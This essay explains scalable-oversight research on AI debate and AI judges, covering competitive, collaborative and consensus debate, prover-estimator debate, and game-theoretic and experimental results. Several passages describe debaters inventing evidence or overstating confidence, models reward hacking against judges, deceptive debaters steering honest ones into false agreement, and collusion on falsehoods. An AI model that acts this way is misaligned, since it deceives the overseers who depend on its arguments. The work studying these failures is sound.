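# AI judges, debate and human-aligned explanations in scalable oversight

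## AI judges, debate and the meanings of a human-aligned explanation

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided. It is needed because a standard method for training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on people's judgment. People rate a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they rated highly, so if a rater misses a mistake, training rewards it.

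Human ratings become less dependable as models improve. A layperson can spot a weak model's errors, but a strong model takes on harder questions, and finding its remaining errors tends to require expertise or a lot of time. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that human feedback may become unreliable once models surpass the people supervising them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people already struggle even to check the facts in a model's answer.

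Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can tell a good result from a bad one. In harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so somebody has to point it out. That objection may have a flaw of its own, which somebody else has to point out, and so on.

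Their proposal turns this regress into a game. Two AI agents receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and both agents learn by playing it repeatedly. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. After training, the agents can give their answers without debating. Many later experiments replace the human judge with a language model, which limits what their results show about human oversight.

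### A word problem about laps

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, built a benchmark called ReaLMistake from 900 responses by the models GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Experts marked each response as containing an error or not, and wrote down why. In one of the tasks, the model has to write a math word problem, with a solution, that meets a list of requirements. One item had these:

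- The problem requires an understanding of relative speed and time on a circular track.
- It includes the phrase "Marla completes 32 laps around the track per hour".
- Its solution involves dividing, and rounding to the nearest whole number.
- The solution includes integers, numbers with one and with two decimal places, and fractions, and no other type of number.

GPT-4 made the track 400 meters long and asked how many kilometers Marla runs in 2.5 hours. Its solution multiplies 32 by 400 to get 12,800 meters an hour, converts that to 12.8 kilometers an hour, and multiplies by 2.5 to get 32 kilometers. The arithmetic is right, but the problem doesn't involve relative speed, because Marla is alone on the track, or rounding, because the answer is a whole number. The annotators marked the response as an error for both reasons and added that the solution has no numbers with two decimal places.

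Kamoi and colleagues held no debate over this item, so the debaters' lines here are invented. The procedure comes from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which ran debates on this benchmark. Two models first check the response separately. If they agree, their answer stands without a debate. Suppose they disagree, and Alice defends "error" while Bob defends "no error". Alice writes that the requirements call for rounding and the solution never rounds. Bob replies that 32 is a whole number, so the requirement holds. Alice answers that the calculation happened to give a whole number, but the solution still did no rounding.

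After two rounds, a judge model reads the transcript. It is prompted to reason about both sides, summarize the key evidence and then pick one of the two answers, so every verdict comes with an explanation. The judge sees only the text that each debater marks as its argument, not the debater's private reasoning. Software flags any quotation that doesn't exactly match the original requirements. Alice can quote the requirement about rounding, but no quotation can show that the solution lacks a rounding step, so the judge has to check the solution itself for that.

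### What an overseer might want from an AI judge

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as either a human or a trusted model, treating the two as interchangeable. But an AI judge can do at least four different jobs for the people in charge, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

One job of AI judges is to stand in for people in research. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as "stand-ins for human judges". Models are cheaper than people, and the study covered nine tasks with about five million model calls, which no panel of human judges could match. But a model may go wrong where a person would not, or the reverse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports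 such a gap in its title. Kenton and colleagues list the absence of people among their study's limitations.

Another job is to label outputs for training. Irving and colleagues saw this coming. Because human time is expensive, they suggested training a model to predict the human judge's decisions and letting it rule on most debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than debating, so the predictor could be less capable than the debaters. Nobody needs to read the verdict in this case; it goes straight into training as a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate in this role, asking whether it gives a weaker judge better reward labels. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) goes a step further and carries out the training. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means learning to score well with the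 judge without doing the task well.)

An AI judge could also settle some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes procedures that choose, for each example, whether a human or an AI does the rating. Jain and colleagues tried a related idea on fact-checking. They combined human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence, and the combination did better than either alone. The judge's usefulness in this role depends on whether its confidence tracks its accuracy. A judge that is often wrong about word problems like Marla's could still be useful here if it is unsure when it is wrong.

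Finally, the judge can write the explanation that a person reads before deciding. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a rater given the answer and a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues similarly found that showing people an AI assistant's explanation, confidence and label led them to rely on it too much, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

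The debate experiments by Kenton, Chen, Jiang and their colleagues mainly test the stand-in job, by measuring how well an AI judge's verdicts match known answers. The two 2026 studies of reward labels test the training job. Jain and colleagues' evidence on sorting cases and on explanations comes from fact-checking without debate. Chen and colleagues examined explanations produced by debates, but a language model made the comparisons, and no person used the explanations to make a decision.

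### Ways to set up the argument

Chen and colleagues classify debates by what the debaters are trying to achieve. In competitive debate, the debaters hold opposite answers and each tries to win the judge's verdict. In consensus-seeking debate, they revise their answers until they agree. In collaborative debate, each debater still has an assigned answer to defend, but its prompt tells it to supply missing evidence, concede valid points and name a way its own argument might fail, all so that the judge can decide well. (Chen and colleagues abbreviate these as CopMAD, CosMAD and ColMAD, where MAD stands for multi-agent debate.)

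Bob is defending the weaker side of the Marla case. Under competitive rules, he has an incentive to keep insisting that 32 counts as rounded. Under consensus-seeking rules, Bob might give in, which would be fine, but Alice might give in instead and drop the objection about rounding before it can affect the verdict. A collaborative Bob would admit that the solution has no rounding step and then present whatever case remains for "no error". Chen and colleagues call it debate hacking when debaters put their assigned incentive ahead of the truth, for example by inventing evidence or overstating their confidence.

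These incentives exist only as instructions in a prompt. Chen and colleagues did not train any model to win or to inform the judge well, and Kenton and colleagues also relied on prompting alone. Their results therefore show how existing models behave when prompted to play a role. Training models on the judge's verdicts could produce different behavior.

Jiang and colleagues' protocol, disagreement resolution, falls between the consensus-seeking and collaborative kinds. It starts from questions on which two models disagree without being assigned opposing sides. Each model looks for the crux, meaning the premise, inference or subquestion in dispute that the disagreement depends on, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. The exchange stops when the two agree, or after five turns. For Alice and Bob, the crux would be whether a solution "involves rounding" if its answer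 was already a whole number.

A common baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer to the judge. Kenton and colleagues let the judge question the consultant, and had it argue for the right answer in half the runs and the wrong answer in the other half. They concede that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Jiang and colleagues use double consultancy, in which two models argue for their answers without seeing each other's arguments, so comparing debate with it shows what the interaction adds. A tougher test for any of these methods is whether the judge does better with it than alone.

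Under information asymmetry, the debaters can see material that the judge cannot. In Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks, for instance, the debaters had the whole article while the judge had only the passages they quoted. Under capability asymmetry, the debaters are more able than the judge, whatever material each can see. The Marla debate has no information asymmetry because Alice, Bob and their judge all see the same requirements and solution, but hiding the requirements from the judge would create one.

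The difference matters because a person overseeing a very capable AI will often have all the documents but be unable to follow the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues call information asymmetry a poor proxy for that situation. Chen and colleagues' main experiments have little asymmetry in information or ability. Their judge sees what the debaters see and runs on the same model as the first debater, so only the second debater can be more capable than the judge.

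### Four things "human-aligned" can mean

Chen and colleagues report that collaborative debate yields more "human-aligned" explanations than competitive debate. That phrase could refer to any of four properties, and an explanation can easily have one without another. The Marla item shows how, because Kamoi and colleagues also asked several models to check GPT-4's response and explain their verdicts. (The models date from early 2024 and are long out of date, which does not matter for drawing the distinctions.)

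Annotation match means that an explanation names the same error that a human annotator named. A newer version of GPT-4 answered "error" and pointed to the missing rounding, which is one of the annotators' complaints. It overlooked relative speed and considered the requirement about types of number satisfied, so the match is partial. Llama 2 70B also answered "error", but on the ground that Marla runs 3.2 kilometers and not 32. That is false. Its verdict agrees with the annotators' and its explanation has nothing in common with theirs. (Kamoi and colleagues file this answer under wrong verdicts, which looks like a slip.)

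Plausibility is how convincing or sensible people find an explanation. Claude 3 Opus went through each specific requirement, declared it met, and concluded that the response had no error. This looks like careful work, and a hurried reader could well prefer it to GPT-4's less orderly answer, though nobody measured how readers responded. The explanation would then be plausible even though it matched none of the errors the annotators found.

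Decision value is how much reading an explanation improves the accuracy of a person's own judgment. GPT-4's incomplete explanation probably scores well here, because the reader only has to check a few lines of arithmetic to see that nothing gets rounded, and one broken requirement is enough to fail the response. Llama's explanation is riskier because, although a trusting reader reaches the right verdict, a careful reader who redoes the multiplication will find that 32 is correct and may wrongly accept the response. Annotation match does not guarantee decision value. A one-sentence explanation that the question does not involve relative speed would match the annotators' first complaint, but it would not help a reader who has forgotten that relative speed means the speed of one moving thing as measured from another.

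Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's answer. Kamoi and colleagues found that swapping the order in which the prompt lists "error" and "no error" changed the share of errors caught by an average of 16 or 27 percentage points across 12 models and three tasks, depending on the prompt's wording. GPT-4 and Claude 3 were less sensitive to the order than the other models. None of the explanations for the Marla item mentions the order of the options. If a model answered "error" partly because of where that word appeared in the prompt, a paragraph about rounding would be unfaithful even if it matched the annotation, convinced the reader and improved the reader's decision.

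Studies use the word "faithful" loosely. Some call an explanation faithful when it keeps to the evidence it cites. Chen and colleagues use the heading "Faithfulness of explanations" for a test of annotation match, which is whether explanations agree with the annotated ones.

Agreeing with people is also different from being correct. When Kamoi and colleagues tested their experts on a sample of GPT-4's word problems, the experts caught 81.8% of the errors. The Marla annotation faults the solution for lacking numbers with two decimal places but not for lacking fractions, although the same requirement lists both and the solution contains neither. One could also read that requirement as a list of permitted types, in which case GPT-4 did not break it. An explanation based on this reading might be right, but it would score lower for matching the annotation.

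The problem grows when human raters disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that scoring AI judges against a single pooled label in such cases often makes them appear to match or surpass people. A good explanation also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), human annotators scored how comprehensively models reasoned about cases before the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 outputs, comprehensiveness barely correlated with whether the model correctly predicted the court's decision (r = 0.08).

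## What game theory predicts about debaters' messages

Irving and colleagues rest the case for competition on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to make a false account fit everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs only one place where it doesn't fit. If the claim is true, each debater's best strategy should be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because the other would expose anything else. Irving and colleagues hope that this holds in every Nash equilibrium of the game. (A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own.)

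One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are up to a billion, and the judge cannot count that far. Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and after about 30 halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

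Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer the result as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and real debaters do not play perfectly.

### Lies that nobody can locate

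Bob wins the argument about primes because he can do the counting himself and knows which half contains the lie. Suppose instead that Alice claims a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob learns from a quick test that the number is not prime, so he knows that Alice is wrong somewhere. But there is no known fast way to find the factors, so whichever range he challenges, Alice is probably right about it.

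Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose by itself in earlier experiments. In their alternative, the prover Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator Bob only states how probable each one is, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim up, and Bob gives probabilities for the new pieces. Alice gains points if these contradict his earlier estimate in the direction she named and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

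In the ten-range example, suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will most likely pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates in the same way in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01, so she earns almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review, where a reviewer who cannot find a bug can still doubt the parts of a program that look risky, and the programmer has to answer with tests.

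But Bob can use the same doubts against an honest argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρ × ε, for some reasonably small number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favorable studies to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all ten of its steps, ρ is 10, because each step can have only a 10% chance of failing even when it is certain that one of them fails.

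Under this condition, an honest prover who can answer all the subclaims can secure a positive average payoff against any estimator. For any dishonest prover whose answers are often wrong, there is an estimator that keeps the average payoff low without needing too much more compute than the prover. The gap between these payoffs shrinks quickly as ρ grows. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, training would need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to detect the gap. With ten subclaims a round, all of them necessary, it would need on the order of 1,000, which is no better than letting Bob challenge subclaims at random.

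The protocol rejects some correct arguments because they are unstable, and mathematical proofs are likely examples. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since a dishonest prover still gains nothing from an unstable argument. The paper's first version defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem, which a July 2026 version corrects. The guarantee covers average payoffs over many debates, so a judge can't use it to determine who is right in a particular one. The transcript also wouldn't explain much to a human reader, because Bob supplies probabilities and no counterarguments.

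### A judge that adds up the evidence

Chen and colleagues model debate differently. They ask what the judge can learn from a debater's message, given what the debater wants, and leave aside how hard it is to lie.

Their judge starts with the two debaters' initial answers and reasons, and forms odds on whether the response contains an error. Each message then shifts the odds. The size of the shift depends on how probable the message would be if there were an error, divided by how probable it would be if there were none. The logarithm of this quotient is the log-likelihood ratio, which serves as the message's weight. A message that is equally probable either way has a weight of zero. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so:

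log-odds after the debate = log-odds from the initial answers + weight of Alice's message + weight of Bob's message

This example returns to the word problem about Marla's laps, with invented numbers. After the initial answers, the judge gives "error" a 60% probability. Alice points out that the solution never rounds, and the judge considers this message twice as likely if there is an error. Bob then falsely claims that the requirements waive rounding when the answer is a whole number. The judge believes him and considers his message six times as likely if there is no error.

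| | Odds, error to no error | Log-odds | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | 3 to 2 | 0.41 | 60% |
| After Alice's message | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 75% |
| After Bob's message | 1 to 2 | −0.69 | 33% |

The verdict wrongly flips to "no error" because the judge updated on the message by a factor of six. A debater who only wants to win would make up that rule whether or not the response had an error, so the message was not evidence either way and the judge should have stayed at 75%.

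The judge in Chen and colleagues' propositions never makes this mistake, because they assume it knows how probable each message really is under each verdict. Such a judge cannot do worse on average by reading more, so their theory can explain why competitive debate fails to help, but not why it does harm. They acknowledge this and attribute the harm to real judges falling short of the ideal.

Adding the weights also assumes that the messages are independent given the truth and the initial answers. Debaters who reply to each other break that assumption. If Bob repeats Alice's point in other words, that point is counted twice.

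### Babbling, consensus and collaboration

Economists call messages cheap talk when sending them doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and nobody can verify them. Chen and colleagues treat competitive debate as cheap talk between two debaters and a judge. Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge's verdict is "error", and Bob's is the probability that it is "no error", regardless of which verdict is correct.

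Such games always have a "babbling equilibrium", in which both debaters say whatever sounds best for their side, regardless of the facts. The judge learns nothing from their arguments and is right to ignore them. If the judge ignores everything, neither debater gains by saying something more informative. The arguments can be fluent and detailed, but they are still babble because the debaters would have made the same ones if the truth had been the opposite.

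The proposition on competitive debate follows from this. Let R₀ be the lowest error rate that the judge can reach from the initial answers alone. A well-chosen judge never has to do worse than R₀, because it can ignore the debate. But no judge can count on doing better, because the debaters may babble. The error rate in the worst equilibrium is therefore exactly R₀. Chen and colleagues point out that this is compatible with experiments in which competition did help, such as some by Kenton and colleagues, since the result shows only that the competitive incentive doesn't guarantee an improvement.

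For consensus-seeking debate, they assume that both debaters want to agree and don't care on what. They describe the result as a filter that keeps only the parts of the discussion the debaters agree on. An ideal judge never does better with the filtered transcript than with the whole one, and it does strictly worse if the discarded disagreements would sometimes have changed its verdict, as Alice's objection about rounding might have. The comparison covers only ideal judges, and a weak judge might do better without arguments it cannot follow.

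Finally, they define collaborative debaters as those rewarded for informing. Each debater's payoff is the mutual information between its message and the truth, which is the average amount by which the message reduces uncertainty about the right verdict. Under their proposition, collaborative debate has an error rate of at most R₀, and a strictly lower one whenever the messages carry any information. Chen and colleagues rank collaboration as at least as good as consensus, and consensus as at least as good as competition.

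### How much the ranking proves

The ranking scores competition by its worst equilibrium and the other two protocols by their best.

This unfairness matters less than one might expect when both debaters know the same things. In a zero-sum game, a player's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium. Since the truth doesn't affect the payoffs, that chance is also the same whether or not the response has an error. The judge therefore says "error" equally often in both cases, even in the best equilibrium. Competition can inform the judge only if the debaters know different things, something restricts what they can say, or the judge can check it. The two theories disagree mostly because Irving and colleagues' claim about lying concerns such restrictions and checks, which the cheap-talk model leaves out.

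Collaborative debaters do well in the model because Chen and colleagues assume that these debaters want to inform the judge. This is a reasonable description of a goal, but it doesn't show that a protocol can produce debaters who have it. The payoff also rewards information rather than truthfulness. A debater that said "error" exactly when there was none would earn the maximum payoff, because an ideal judge would know to reverse every statement, but a real judge would believe the statements and get every verdict wrong.

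Chen and colleagues suggest training models on this payoff in future. But computing how much a message reveals about the right answer requires knowing that answer, and scalable oversight is meant for cases where nobody does. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it. They argued that without an independent definition of honesty, the debaters could collude on false statements that agree with each other.

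Informative messages lower the judge's error rate only if they sometimes change its verdict, so the strict improvement that Chen and colleagues state for collaborative debate does not follow. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that a response has an error, and a message will either raise that confidence to 95% or lower it to 85%, with equal odds. The message is informative, but the judge says "error" either way. Its chance of being wrong was 10% before the message and is 5% or 15% afterwards, which still averages 10%. Chen and colleagues' proof shows that the judge sometimes becomes more certain, but does not account for the times it becomes less certain, which can cancel out the gain.

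The fix is to add a condition that the paper's main text attaches to consensus-seeking debate, which is that the information would sometimes overturn the decision. If one message in ten lowered the judge's confidence in its decision from 90% to 40%, so that it reversed the decision, and the other nine raised it to about 95.6%, the error rate would fall from 10% to 8%. Information that doesn't change the verdict can still be useful, since a judge that decides which cases to pass to a person would benefit from knowing whether its confidence should be 95% or 85%.

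The ranking of collaboration above consensus has another weakness. Its proof compares the same transcript before and after filtering, but debaters who want to agree would presumably write different transcripts from debaters who want to inform.

### Do checked quotations make talk less cheap?

The babbling argument applies only if debaters can say the same things whatever the truth is. Quotations that software has matched against the source are an exception, because a debater can produce one only if the source contains those words. Irving and colleagues saw the need for something like this, writing that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

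Economists study such situations as disclosure games, in which interested parties can hide evidence but cannot fake it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between the parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, since such a person can ask why a party with good evidence would stay silent. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the same work as showing that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

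Two debaters with opposite answers meet that condition, since one of them always benefits from the truth. This is a real argument for competition that the cheap-talk model leaves out. But the condition helps only if the debater with the right answer has evidence that establishes it, and no quotation can prove that Marla's solution lacks a step. Checking that a quotation is exact also doesn't check how the debater interprets it. Bob could quote the requirement about rounding correctly and insist that a whole number satisfies it. Chen and colleagues observed debaters misinterpreting the task's requirements in competitive debates, and a check for exact wording would not catch this failure.

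A transcript with checked quotations contains some evidence and much cheap talk about what the evidence means. Chen and colleagues identify quotation checks as what keeps collaborative debaters truthful, but the same software could check quotations in a competitive debate.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models senders who may each hold a piece of hard evidence and either show it or pretend to have none. When showing and hiding are both free, a sender behaves as it would alone. When showing evidence is costly, a sender holds back anything whose benefit doesn't cover the cost. Adding a second sender makes the first hold back more, since it expects the other's evidence to move the decision maker toward the truth anyway. The decision maker can end up worse off than with one sender, even if the two senders have opposite interests. When hiding evidence is costly,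 the effect reverses and each sender's disclosures encourage the other's.

Kartik and colleagues had courts and companies in mind, but AI debates have similar costs. Jiang and colleagues limit their competing debaters to 150 words per argument, so each piece of evidence leaves less room for anything else. A rule that penalizes a debater when its opponent exposes an omission would instead make hiding evidence costly. If the analogy holds, whether a rival helps the judge depends partly on such rules.

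Kartik and colleagues cite earlier models in which several senders inform a decision maker through cheap talk alone. But adding cheap talk to their own game, where senders care only about what the decision maker ends up believing, would change nothing.

### When debaters may change their minds

In disagreement resolution, the models can settle the dispute before the judge rules. Jiang and colleagues analyze disputes in which exactly one of the two models starts out right. These can end in three ways, which they call exit modes:

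- In a truth consensus, both models hold the right answer.
- In an agreement trap, both hold the wrong answer.
- In a disagreement collapse, they still disagree when the turns run out.

A standard debate always ends in disagreement collapse, because neither side may switch.

The judge's accuracy depends on how often each ending occurs. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the models agree, and otherwise nearly always picks one of the two answers on offer. This gives approximately:

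accuracy = (share of truth consensus × chance that the judge accepts an agreed answer) + (share of disagreement collapse × chance that the judge picks the right side)

The second term also includes the small chance that the judge picks neither side, which the example below ignores. Agreement traps contribute only in the rare cases when the judge rejects the agreed answer.

Suppose that 60 of 100 disputes end in truth consensus, 30 in an agreement trap and 10 in disagreement collapse. The judge accepts 99% of agreed answers and picks the right side in 60% of open disputes. Its accuracy is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.60, or 65.4%. In a standard debate all 100 disputes stay open, and the same judge gets 60%. The comparison changes with the judge's ability, if one assumes that the judge is equally good at open disputes under both protocols:

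| Judge picks the right side in open disputes | Accuracy with disagreement resolution | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.4% | 50% |
| 60% | 65.4% | 60% |
| 90% | 68.4% | 90% |

With these numbers, debate is the better choice when the judge picks the right side more than 66% of the time. Disagreement resolution leaves the judge little to decide, which limits both the harm from a weak judge and the benefit of a strong one.

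In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the two models agreed. The paper's accuracy figures imply that more than 200 of those were wrong. Although the paper describes the judge as verifying the models' consensus, it hardly verified anything, so in practice the two models decided the answer.

### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues' third theorem is that, for a weak enough judge, disagreement resolution is at least as accurate as debate if both models are reasonably well calibrated. Calibration normally means that confidence matches accuracy, so a model is right in 80% of cases where it is 80% sure.

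They measure it with a score β. Take the model's confidence in the correct answer, and compare it with 1 if the model ends up holding that answer and with 0 if it doesn't. β is the average squared difference. According to their lemma, a model that picks the answer it finds more likely ends up wrong with a probability of at most 4β. The probability that both models end up right is then at least 1 − 8β. If β is close to zero, almost every dispute ends in truth consensus. A very weak judge of a standard debate, by contrast, picks the right side about half the time. (This is an assumption too. A weak judge can do worse than a coin flip if the wrong side argues better.)

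But the lemma is false as stated. Suppose a model is certain of the wrong answer. Its confidence in the correct answer is 0, and it doesn't choose the correct answer, so the difference is 0 and β is 0. The lemma then implies that this model never errs, although it is always wrong. The problem is that the score compares the model's confidence with its own choice, not with the truth. One can fix this by always comparing the confidence with 1, the true value for the correct answer. But then a low score means that the model is confident in the correct answer, so a theorem that assumes low scores for both models already assumes most of what it is meant to prove.

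The experiments could not have met the theorem's condition. Jiang and colleagues had the models report high, medium or low confidence and converted these to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. These values all differ from 0 and 1 by at least 0.25, so β is at least 0.0625. At that minimum, 1 − 8β is 0.5, which is no better than the weak judge's coin flip. The measured scores were between 0.068 and 0.135 when a model kept or adopted the right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when it kept or adopted the wrong one. Disagreement resolution beat debate in most of their tests, but the theorem does not explain why.

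### Debaters that set out to deceive

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. If a model is fundamentally dishonest, they write, debate and disagreement resolution are "similarly vulnerable". This fits poorly with their claim, in the same introduction, that disagreement resolution is structurally safer because a liar can win a debate by being more convincing than an honest opponent. A convincing liar could also talk an honest model into an agreement trap. In a debate, the honest model would keep objecting until the end, but here the judge would see two models that agree, and judges almost always accept agreed answers.

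Chen and colleagues' result for collaborative debate doesn't cover this case either, because a deceptive debater isn't collaborative by their definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds against any prover strategy, including a deceptive one. It requires an estimator trained to respond well to that prover, and it applies to a protocol in which one side only states probabilities. The experiments by Chen, Jiang and their colleagues didn't test that guarantee, because they used prompted models that argue in ordinary prose.

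## Experiments with AI judges and competing debaters

Chen and colleagues' cheap-talk model predicts that a judge cannot count on learning anything from two debaters who only want to win, but Irving and colleagues expected such a judge to learn a lot. Researchers have tested these predictions by having weaker models answer questions with and without reading a debate between stronger models, then comparing their responses with the known correct answers.

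### Prompted debaters

The broadest early test is the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). All four models are now out of date, so the study matters mainly for the pattern of its results. Every question had two possible answers. Three of the nine tasks were reading tasks in which only the debaters saw the article. Five were text questions, ranging from grade-school mathematics to graduate-level science, in which the judges had the same information as the debaters. The ninth added images.

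On the reading tasks, three of the four judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy or without the article. Khan and colleagues had already found the same advantage on one of these tasks. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better after a debate than without the article. Debate passed on some of the hidden text, but every judge did best when it read the article itself.

On the text questions with nothing hidden, the effect depended on the judge:

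| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. One p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence of a benefit. Debate beat consultancy on these questions, but Kenton and colleagues' version of consultancy was probably easy to beat.

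Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Both sides wrote at the same time, so in a one-round debate neither could reply to the other. Any benefit to the judges therefore apparently didn't come from rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, which would leave them unpracticed at judging arguments.

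Debate looked more encouraging in a separate analysis of the answers that the debating model would have chosen itself. The model chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. When a lone consultant argued for its own choice, the judges tended to accept it even when it was wrong. With an opponent present, they were somewhat less accurate when the choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. This tradeoff may be worthwhile in training, where approving a wrong answer reinforces it.

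In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the judges and debaters more systematically. They gave each model two Elo ratings, as in chess, one for judging and one for debating. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but were no better at getting the judge to pick the wrong side. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that a good judge could withstand very persuasive debaters. However, a more capable judge also knows more of the answers without any debate. They acknowledge that the debaters' lack of improvement is unsurprising too, because every debater faces an opponent.

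From these trends they estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the overseen model is 400 Elo points ahead in general ability. Their estimates for the three other oversight games were between 9.4% and 13.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites debate's success rate as the highest among the protocols tested, which is true but misleading, because a judge who flips a coin is right in half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate at that gap is therefore barely better than guessing.

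### Verdicts as reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tests debate as a source of reward labels. A proposer writes an answer, and the judge labels it correct or incorrect. In training, this label would be the reward. Accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, since rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

The judge worked under four conditions:

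- It saw the problem and the proposer's answer, which is closest to ordinary AI feedback.
- It also saw the proposer defend the answer, as in consultancy.
- It saw the answer and one critique by a second copy of the stronger model.
- It saw the answer, the critique and further rounds of argument from both sides.

The proposer argued for its own answer, and the critic decided whether to agree. Neither had to defend a claim it judged false, so consultancy is a fairer baseline here than in Kenton and colleagues' main experiments.

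The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of colored grids. In every pairing the debater could solve more problems than the judge. The gap was widest on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5%. In June 2026 the same researchers, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics and published scores for all four conditions:

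| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | With defense | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
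| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "correct" verdicts and the F1 for "incorrect" verdicts. F1 combines precision and recall. A judge that accepted every one of Opus 4.6's answers would be right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.378 because it would never catch an error.

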